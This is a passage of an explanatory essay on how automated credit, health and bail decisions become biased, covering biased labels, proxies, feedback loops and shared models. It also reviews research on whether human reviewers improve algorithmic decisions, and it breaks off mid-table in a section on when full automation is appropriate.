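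The example assumes that the groups are equally creditworthy. If employers discriminated against group B, its members might lose their jobs and default more often. A model trained on repayment would predict those defaults correctly and refuse more applicants from group B. Changing the label removes the officers' mistakes but not the unequal circumstances that affect whether people repay.

*Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* tests this on real loans, averaging about $450, from an Asian micro-lending platform whose staff favoured women. For one month the platform approved every applicant, which showed who would repay. The paper compares the approval rates of women and men among people who would repay.

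| Who decides | Women's lead with the staff's biases | Women's lead with both biases removed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 9.69 points | 2.48 points |
| A model trained on repayment of the loans staff approved | 7.49 points | 5.57 points |

The staff figures come from a statistical model of the staff's decisions, which let the researchers switch off both the staff's preference for women and their belief that women were better risks. Replacing the staff with a model trained on repayment raised expected profit by about 11% but cut the gap by less than a quarter. Part of the remaining gap came from the staff's choice of whom to lend to, since the model's gap fell to 5.57 points when the researchers simulated unbiased approvals. The rest must have another source. Women on the platform generally repaid better than men, so the model may have rated some men too low because they resembled men who defaulted.

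### A label that measures the wrong thing

A label can contain no one's opinion and still be a poor measure of what the decision is about. Many US health systems use software to find the patients with the greatest health needs, for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product that instead predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

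Obermeyer and colleagues had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. On average, the Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). The researchers attribute the lower spending relative to illness to unequal access to care. A model that predicts cost therefore underestimates how sick Black patients are.

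The software automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. If the software had ranked equally sick patients equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those getting extra help, instead of 17.7%.

Testing how well the software predicted costs would have revealed little wrong, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost rather than cost alone, and it cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

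Lenders can make the same kind of mistake. If a lender trains its model to predict profit, a careful borrower who repays early will rank below one who runs up late fees.

### Proxies for group membership

A proxy is a piece of information that stands in for another, as an address can for race. In the two-group example, the model could copy the officers' marks only because the files showed who lived in the district. Suppose the lender deletes the district and nothing else in the files reveals it. The officers marked 1,050 of the 1,200 sound applicants as sound. The model can no longer distinguish the 150 they marked down, so it gives every sound applicant an 87.5% chance of a good mark. With any cut-off below that, it approves all 1,200, even though its label is still the officers' biased opinion.

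A surname, a school, an employer and a bank branch may each reveal little about where someone lives, but a model can combine them to infer it.

Language models can have such associations before a lender supplies any data. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took real mortgage applications that US lenders had denied in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each application, replacing the neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. They kept the applicant's income, debts and loan the same. They asked four small open models to approve or deny both versions of 8,373 applications and give reasons.

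Three of the four models denied applications clearly more often with a minority neighbourhood than with a White one. The widest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a White one. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried adding instructions against bias. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points, for the three models with clear gaps.

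| Model | No added instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood halved the largest gap but slightly widened Qwen's. A general instruction to be fair and obey the law against credit discrimination widened Qwen's gap further, to 6.8 points. No instruction reduced the gap in all four models.

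The reasons for denial differed too. When Mistral denied both the Hispanic-area and White-area versions of a New York application, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the Hispanic-area versions and 7.7% of the White-area versions. An applicant can do little with that reason. "Other" was significantly more common for the minority area in 20 of the 60 comparisons across the four models, five states and three racial groups, and in 35 with the general fairness instruction. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often for minority areas in several comparisons, although the applications contained no credit history.

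These gaps probably overstate what a careful lender would see. Leaving credit scores out of the prompts may have given the neighbourhood more weight. The prompts also stated the neighbourhood's minority share as a number, which a lender could delete. Agarwal and colleagues used a non-standard prompt format that may have weakened the anti-bias instructions. The models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about those systems. Still, the uneven effect of the instructions is a good reason to withhold information that a model shouldn't use, rather than ask the model to disregard it.

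### What a blind model gets wrong

Withholding race and gender has its own drawback. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. Software approved and priced every loan without human intervention and without using race or gender. The researchers had all the borrower information that the platform's risk model used. They estimated race from names and locations, and gender from first names.

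A lender that prices risk accurately should earn a similar return from each group, because the higher rates it charges riskier borrowers offset their higher default losses. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has charged that group too much for its risk. On the platform studied, loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. By this test, the platform undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women relative to their risk.

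Coots and colleagues found that neither the platform's return targets nor differences in how much people shopped around explained the gaps. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but Black borrowers and men were among the groups with the highest targets, so those targets should have produced gaps in the opposite direction.

The most likely cause is error in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same data. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. The platform's prices fit this explanation, because among borrowers paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. One possible reason is that credit files don't record whether relatives can help a borrower through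 a bad month, which varies among people with the same income and debts.

Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected the errors. It would also have lowered approvals of Black borrowers by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Approvals of women would have risen by 1.5 points. US law forbids lenders to use race or gender in this way, so a lender there may have to choose between ignoring race and charging equally risky people the same price.

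The error barely showed in the model's overall accuracy. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the blind model rated the defaulter as riskier 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% when race and gender were added.

The audit covers only prices, so the platform could have wrongly refused many Black applicants without affecting these returns. Its result is also the opposite of that in the mortgage study by Bartlett and colleagues, in which Black and Latino borrowers paid too much. The products and lenders differ, but the contrast suggests that an automated lender's bias does not always hurt the groups that human lenders have treated worst.

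### Flexible models and thin files

A more capable model can widen the gap between groups even as its predictions improve. Suppose an old model gives a set of borrowers an 8% risk of default, and a more flexible one finds that half have a 5% risk and half have an 11% risk. If 70% of the group A borrowers are in the safer half but only 30% of the group B borrowers are, a lender with a 10% cut-off would accept everyone under the old model but refuse 30% of group A and 70% of group B under the new one. If the new estimates are right, the old model underestimated the riskier half's risk, and the wider gap comes from greater accuracy.

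*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) found, using US mortgage data, that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain when machine learning replaced traditional models for predicting default. In a simulated credit market, machine learning also increased the differences in interest rates, both between groups and within them. The paper attributes this mainly to the machine learning models' flexibility, and less to their ability to work out a borrower's race from other information.

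By contrast, the later paper *Credit Scores* (2024) reports that a machine-learning score would rate low-income, young and minority consumers more favourably than conventional credit scores do. How a flexible model affects a group seems to depend partly on what the model replaces.

No model can make up for information that isn't in the file. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the applicants have a 4% risk of default and half have a 20% risk. Members of the first group have long credit histories, so the model can distinguish the two halves, and a lender with a 10% cut-off accepts the safer half. Members of the second group have hardly any credit history, so the model gives each of them the average risk, 12%. The lender refuses them all, including the safer half, even though the model's average estimate is right for both groups. With a 15% cut-off, the lender would accept everyone in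 the second group, even the applicants with a 20% risk.

In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores in the US mortgage market were noisier for disadvantaged groups, mainly because their files held less information rather than because the scoring model fitted them badly. Better prediction technology therefore could not fix the problem. This finding is compatible with the more favourable scores in *Credit Scores*, because a new model can raise a group's average score without getting much better at telling its safe members from its risky ones.

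A model can also serve a small group poorly because it has too few examples from that group. If 9,500 of a lender's 10,000 past borrowers come from group A, a pattern found only in group B has little influence on the model. Data from more loans to group B would help with that, but it would not fill in a new applicant's missing credit history.

Lenders may try to protect such applicants by sending uncertain cases to a person. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that under-represented borrowers would then face extra review more often. Some of the uncertainty may come from a badly fitted model, which the lender could fix for all applicants.

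### When decisions create the next data

A self-retraining system learns from a world that its earlier decisions have changed. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five ways this happens, all of which can occur in lending.

| What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Who applies | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
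| The person's circumstances | A shopkeeper who can't borrow to buy stock earns less |
| The person's record | Repaying a loan raises a credit score, but someone without a loan gets no chance to do so |
| The outcome | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
| The data for retraining | The lender sees repayment only from people it accepted |

An automated decision can make a wrong prediction come true. Suppose a borrower would have an 8% risk of default at an interest rate of 12%. The model estimates the risk at 14%, so the lender charges 20%, and the larger payments raise the real risk to 14%. Retraining on repayment records doesn't correct the error, because the higher rate has made those records match the original estimate.

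Retraining every month can correct a model's lenient errors quickly while leaving its harsh ones in place for years. If the model is too lenient towards market traders, the lender makes the loans, sees the defaults and can correct the estimate. If the model is too harsh, the lender refuses the traders and doesn't see whether they would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels.

Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias. It could reduce bias if, for example, a lender started accepting people it used to refuse, and their repayments raised its estimate of how likely similar applicants are to repay. In the fintech case, the platform lent to Black borrowers and recorded their defaults, but a model that cannot use race may keep underestimating Black borrowers' risk no matter how many loans it learns from.

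### The same error in every case

If a model wrongly refuses an applicant, it will refuse them again when they reapply with the same details, whereas someone refused by a harsh officer may get a fairer one next time.

The problem grows when several lenders use the same model. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 10% of sound applicants. If their errors are unrelated, all three will wrongly refuse only one sound applicant in a thousand, but if they use the same model and cut-off, all three will wrongly refuse the same one in ten. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference in its own figures.

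Tools like the health software assess about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates cited by Obermeyer and colleagues, so a single design choice can affect many people. A shared model is also easier to correct, because one change to it, such as a new label, changes every later decision.

### Automating the analyst too

Most of the faults described so far began with choices people made when building a model. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, automates some of those choices. The user supplies data and a measure of success. The software then tries many algorithms and settings and returns the combination that scores best.

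Automated machine learning (AutoML) leaves an analyst less room to favour a familiar method, or to keep adjusting a model until it gives the result a manager wants. But *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) points out that AutoML mostly covers the modelling stage. People still define the problem, choose the data, judge whether the finished model serves its purpose, and plan how to run it. Health costs were chosen as the label before any modelling began, so an automated search would have predicted costs very well and left the bias in place.

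Some AutoML systems also search for models that meet a numerical standard of fairness. Two common standards give opposite verdicts on the model that copied the officers' marks:

- Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. The model fails, because it approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B.
- Equalised odds requires that sound applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups, and that unsound applicants do too. The model passes if the officers' marks define who is sound. If repayment defines it, the model fails, because it approves all the sound applicants in group A and only 75% of those in group B.

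A search that used equalised odds and the officers' marks would therefore rate the biased model as perfectly fair. Demographic parity detects the bias here, but where groups actually differ in how often they repay, even a model that made no mistakes would fail it. Somebody has to decide whether to trust the marks, and can't do so from the marks alone. Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness cannot be automated, although they think AutoML can help by making it quicker to compare models on several standards.

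Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, accept that automation can partly reduce human bias, and that a person who steers the search can push it towards an unfair model as well as away from one. But they consider removing human oversight "far more dangerous", partly because heavily automated systems are harder to inspect, and partly because users with little knowledge of machine learning tend to overestimate how well they understand the models these systems produce.

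Lindauer and colleagues offer this as an opinion and report no experiment comparing the bias of models built with and without human oversight. The audits give their view some support. The health software predicted costs well, and adding race and gender to the lending model barely improved its ranking of borrowers, so a search for the most accurate model would have been unlikely to correct either fault. Researchers found both by checking whether the predictions meant the same thing for different groups.

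This supports having people oversee the model, which is different from having someone approve each decision. An officer who reviewed one loan file at a time could not have seen that loans to women were earning 0.8 percentage points more than loans to men, because that difference appears only in the combined repayments on thousands of loans.

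## Does a person checking each decision make it better?

A loan officer who must approve each of a model's decisions can improve on the model only if they can tell its mistakes from its correct decisions. Reviewers can fail by accepting wrong decisions or by overriding right ones, and fixing one problem can worsen the other. For example, an officer told to trust the model less will probably overturn more bad decisions but also more good ones.

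### Accepting wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) draws on decades of research that divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a loan officer refuses an applicant on the model's recommendation even though the payslip in the file contradicts the income the model used. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when the automated payroll checker misses a forged payslip and the officer never looks at it. Experts make these mistakes too. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output.

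Rare errors are especially hard to catch. If a model is right 98% of the time, an officer reads 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one, and each correct one gives the officer less reason to read the next closely.

Time pressure can have the same effect without any AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 debt-collection cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, a ruling for the creditor because the debtor did not respond. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against files that average 55 pages. The court should have granted no judgment in 4% of the cases and awarded less money in 10%. Among 92 requests in the sample, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers audited, although six had defects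 serious enough for rejection.

A person who only checks decisions also gets less practice at making them. People who no longer do a task themselves are slower to notice when the system fails and less able to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Green cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that organisations often automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge the machine's work. A loan officer who has never decided a case unaided would have little experience to draw on when the model's recommendation looked odd.

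Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that reviewers were better at catching small errors than large ones, which makes their checks less useful. The experiment had 292 participants in Switzerland, just over half of them students at one university. They predicted how US high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. Each participant received recommendations from either a statistical model or another person, and knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Of the participants, 184 could adjust the recommendation and the rest had to accept it.

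People who could adjust the recommendations changed those with large errors less often, and by smaller amounts, than those with small errors. Overall, their adjustments reduced accuracy. The loss appeared somewhat larger when the recommendation came from the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. Despite the loss of accuracy, people who could make adjustments rated their confidence in the final predictions at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not.

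One likely reason is that the model made its largest errors on unusual students, whose profiles also misled the participants. The participants had no information about a student beyond the model's inputs, and they got no feedback on their accuracy during the experiment. A loan officer who sees only the model's inputs, and learns about defaults months later if at all, is in a similar position.

### Overriding right ones

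Suppose a model decides correctly in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong decisions but overturns a share *f* of its right ones. For a yes-or-no decision, the final accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

Review improves on the model only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, which means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. This gets harder as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong decisions to correct and more right ones to overturn. The table shows what happens to 10,000 applications if an officer corrects 40% of the wrong decisions and overturns 4% of the right ones.

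| Model's accuracy | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Effect of the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 320 | 480 fewer errors |
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 40 fewer errors |
| 95% | 200 | 380 | 180 more errors |

A real officer might override less often as the model improves, so the figures only illustrate the problem. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If jailing a harmless defendant is much worse than releasing a risky one, a judge who overrides decisions to jail people could improve outcomes even if fewer than half of those overrides are right.

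The most direct evidence on real overrides comes from bail judges in one US city. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines judges who received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The data begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

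Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers dealt with selective labels by comparing strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants. They used this comparison to estimate how often defendants would have committed misconduct if judges had released more of them. They could then compare each judge's record with the algorithm's estimated record at the same release rate.

90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have. Most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely than the others to overreact to striking events. For instance, a judge who has just read about a violent crime should not treat it as evidence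 about an unrelated defendant.

The result doesn't justify trusting judges' discretion in general, though it doesn't show that discretion is worthless. A court that let only its best judges override the algorithm might do better than the algorithm alone, but it would first have to identify those judges from outcomes it only partly observes. Putting all judges under more pressure doesn't seem to be enough. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed.

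#### Overrides that widen a racial gap

Judges may follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame, even if it tells them nothing new. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a 2011 reform in Kentucky, where judges decided on bail over the phone in a few minutes. They could already hear whether a checklist rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The reform kept the ratings but added a recommendation not to require money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge could override it by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

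Lenient decisions for these defendants rose from 31% to 46%. Part of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the ratings. Allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Judges were probably more lenient because they could point to the recommendation if a released defendant went on to commit a crime.

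Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the recommendation was against it. Albright found that they overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Megan Stevenson, who has also studied the reform, told The Intercept (2020) that judges interpreted "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants.

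A recommendation can therefore help both groups and still widen the gap between them. Suppose judges set lenient bail for 30% of Black defendants and 30% of equally risky white defendants. If the recommendation raises the figure to 50% for white defendants and 42% for Black defendants, both groups benefit, but a gap of 8 percentage points opens between them. Applying the recommendation automatically would have prevented this gap, though any bias in the checklist would have remained.

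Full automation would also have blocked some useful overrides. The checklist counted the lack of a permanent address as a sign of risk, but a manager at a bail charity told The Intercept that its homeless clients did return to court with its help. A judge who knew about that help would have had good reason to depart from the score.

### Person, machine or both

Bail is only one kind of decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The researchers converted the 370 resulting comparisons to Hedges' *g*, a measure of the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

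| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content was not statistically significant on its own, but it differed significantly from the loss for decisions. The last row matters most for a lender considering full automation, because when the AI performed better than the person, adding the person usually made the results worse than leaving the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as an officer does when approving a model's recommendation.

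In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per hundred images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

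Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. In most of the experiments, people and the AI both worked on the whole problem. Only three divided the work between them in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to show a gain. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone argues that organisations should redesign the work so that people and AI each do what they do better, rather than give up on combining the two.

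The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Human review usually made results worse when the AI was better than the person at the task, and AI systems have since improved enough that this is now true of many more tasks. This applies more to reading documents than to predicting default. A better language model can extract facts from a bank statement more reliably, but it can't predict that an applicant is about to lose a job. Newer systems can also make their outputs easier to check, which most of the older experiments did not test.

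### Output that a reviewer can check

After their audit of the Los Angeles court, Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for reviewing default judgments, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant assesses whether the case meets each legal requirement and cites the relevant lines or tables in the court file. Software first confirms that the quoted passages appear in the file. A reviewer who doubts the date of a last payment can click through to the page where it appears instead of searching through 55 pages.

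The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and asked each to review 12 cases. Half the students used the assistant, and they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and took about a quarter less time per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's wrong answers but accepted some.

That comparison shows that the assistant helped people, but it is less certain that people helped the assistant. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant. Students using the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the improvements were not statistically significant. On the seventh, checking that the creditor had not asked for more than the original complaint allowed, the assistant alone scored 93% and the students using it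 scored 91%.

Even so, the assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, and adding a person did not cause the loss of accuracy usually seen in the older experiments. The cited passages are useful because the requirements are mostly factual. A loan officer could check a cited payslip in the same way, but no document in the file can confirm a 12% estimate of default risk. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, so court staff with only four minutes might catch fewer of the assistant's mistakes.

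### Reviewers with information of their own

College advisers can learn things about students that a model cannot learn from their records. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a programme at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk of falling behind and advisers decided how to help. Five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings over four years. In a randomised trial, students in the programme earned higher grades and more credits than those with ordinary advising.

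To see whether advisers used information that an algorithm would lack, the researchers compared students who looked alike in the data available to it. If, for example, students sent to career counselling later did systematically better or worse than the others, the advisers might have been responding to something missing from the data. By this test, about two thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on such information. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

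The test can't prove that the advisers chose well, because career counselling could improve students' results even if advisers assigned it at random. The trial also compared the whole programme with ordinary advising and had no group that received only the software's advice. It therefore supports the claim that people contributed something, but it doesn't show how much worse the software would have done alone.

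Evidence from child-welfare screeners bears more directly on overrides. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners see an algorithm's risk score before deciding whether to investigate a call about possible neglect or abuse. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of such screeners. Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation was 9%, but would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A smaller gap does not show that the screeners' decisions were more accurate, but their ability to spot wrong scores, which they could compare with the caller's account, contrasts with Sele and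 Chugunova's experiment.

Parole officers have also had good results from overriding an algorithm in one direction. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that reoffending fell when officers supervised people more closely than the algorithm recommended. The officers may have recognised risks the algorithm missed, or closer supervision may reduce reoffending among most people who receive it. In the second case, the fall would be little evidence of the officers' skill in choosing cases.

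#### Experts who are hard to sway

Experts do not always defer to a score. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective US university that received 19,545 applications in the round they studied. They built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10 on how likely the university was to admit them, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants, typically by one or two points.

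Showing the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The university admitted only 5.44% of applicants, so an increase of about one point, which is within the margin of error, would raise an applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter.

The officers therefore showed no clear sign of automation bias, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they made good decisions. A reviewer who ignores a score avoids its mistakes but also loses any useful information in it. The difference from Kentucky may be partly due to how each system presented its output. The admissions officers saw a number with no cut-off, alongside essays and reference letters, while the Kentucky judges received a recommended decision that could shield them from blame.

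### When people add something of their own

The best results for fairness come from a study in which people did more than review the machine's choices. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look through the recommendations before searching the database themselves, or go straight to their own search. The site hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

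Kaya and Bogers divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

| Source of the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used both, all candidates contacted | 0.85 |
| Of these, candidates from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Of these, candidates from the recruiters' own search | 0.88 |

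Reviewing the AI's list made the selection more equal, but still less equal than the lists of recruiters who had ignored the AI. The combined process did better because recruiters also found candidates themselves after seeing the recommendations. A company that only let its recruiters approve or reject the AI's suggestions would have missed this gain.

Two features of the study make the cause of its result uncertain. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy, so the vacancies where they used them may have differed from the others in ways that affected the ratio. The ratio also compares women and men across all available CVs, whether or not they suited the job. If a month's vacancies were mainly for electricians and most electricians in the database were men, even a fair search would produce a ratio below 1. Kaya and Bogers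 suspect that the AI learned some of its bias from the years when recruiters could see names and photos.

Doctors and AI systems can also do well together when each first answers independently. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research on more than 2,100 written medical cases, with over 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five AI models. The researchers pooled these diagnoses to simulate groups. Mixed groups were more accurate than all-human or all-AI groups because people and AI models made different kinds of errors, and a person often knew the answer when the AI models failed.

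This fits Arbuzov's model, in which a panel gains little from judges who share the same bias. But pooling is different from review. No doctor in these simulated groups saw a machine's diagnosis before settling on one, so automation bias could not occur. The study also used an earlier generation of AI models, and the doctors worked from written cases instead of examining patients.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

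If review works only in some settings, a general rule that a person must check each decision could do harm. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress the official's discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't provide the promised protection, and that promising it makes officials and the public more willing to accept bad algorithms.

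Green argues that an agency that doesn't trust its software should fix it or stop using it, and that adding a reviewer gives the agency a reason to do neither. If the software makes too many mistakes, a reviewer who can't spot them won't correct them. If it ignores something the decision should consider, people tend to give too much weight to the factors it does include.

Green's example from the courts is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that must not change them.

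Oversight can also shift blame to people with little control over the system. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false match from facial recognition software. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match more carefully, but senior officials had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool.

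The best reply to Green is that reviewers with suitable training and information can help. The results for law students, child-welfare screeners and the best bail judges all give this some support, and most of that evidence appeared after Green's article. Green accepts that better designs might improve oversight, and mentions experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The disagreement is therefore partly about the burden of proof. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit it for public approval, before they use an algorithm. The newer results don't undermine this demand, because the success of trained law students reading cited documents is weak evidence about an agency's own staff approving unexplained risk scores.

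Green's argument does not lead directly to full automation either. If a reviewer fails to make a bad system safe, removing the reviewer won't make it safe. Green explicitly rejects governments relying on software alone.

### What separates good review from bad

The clearest difference is whether reviewers have relevant information that the model lacks. The students predicting maths results had none and made the predictions worse, while the best bail judges appear to have had some and used it well. A loan officer is therefore more likely to improve a decision by phoning an employer about a gap in the payroll record than by rereading the income and debts already in the model. Extra information can also mislead. Grove and colleagues found that experts fell further behind formulas when they had interviews, so a lender would still need to test whether the phone calls help.

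When reviewers have no extra information, they need an easier way to check the output than redoing the work, such as following a citation to a payslip. An explanation that merely sounds convincing doesn't help them check, and Green cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to trust wrong recommendations.

Having people do some independent work, as the Danish recruiters and the doctors did, also seems to help. No study here varied all these conditions at once, so their relative importance is unknown. Independent work costs more, and a lender whose officers form their own view of every application saves little labour by automating.

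Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. A lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes (the selective labels problem), so it can check an officer's decision to overturn a refusal, but not a decision to overturn an approval.

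## When is a fully automated decision appropriate?

If officers who check every decision add little, a lender can let the model decide alone, leave the decisions to officers, or divide the cases between them. The best arrangement depends on the kind of decision, the consequences of a mistake, and whether the model or the officers are better at each type of case.

### The decision and the people

Ivanov proposes that a fully automated decision should be quick, standardised, frequent, low in harm and made within a well-defined context. Complex decisions with very uncertain outcomes and significant ethical issues need a person in or on the loop, and people should make any decision that requires high transparency. The paper is conceptual, so these criteria rest on reasoning and still need testing.

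Methnani and colleagues consider full automation more appropriate where people lack the local knowledge, expertise or reaction time to respond well. One of their examples is a driver-assistance system that overrides the driver to avoid a collision. This decision fails Ivanov's test of low harm because braking at the wrong moment can kill, but a driver who reacts too late does worse than the system. Slow loan officers are not a reason to automate loan decisions, because an application can wait an hour.

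The evidence on lending, bail and health care suggests some further conditions. The first is that the organisation can see how its decisions turn out. Selective labels make this difficult for lenders and judges, and *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) adds that seeing only their lenient mistakes may lead them to be too harsh. A lender that has never tested its refusals doesn't know its model's error rate, so it can't tell whether the model makes better decisions than its loan officers.

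Another condition is that the organisation can reverse a wrong decision before it does lasting damage. Whether it can depends partly on procedure. If a benefits agency stops paying at once, a claimant who wins an appeal six months later may already have been evicted, and back pay won't undo that. Continuing to pay during the appeal lets the agency correct a mistake with little harm to the claimant.

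Finally, the machine should be at least as accurate as the people it replaces for every group it affects. Accuracy can improve overall but fall for a small group, as in this invented example.

| | Group A (9,000 applicants) | Group B (1,000 applicants) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
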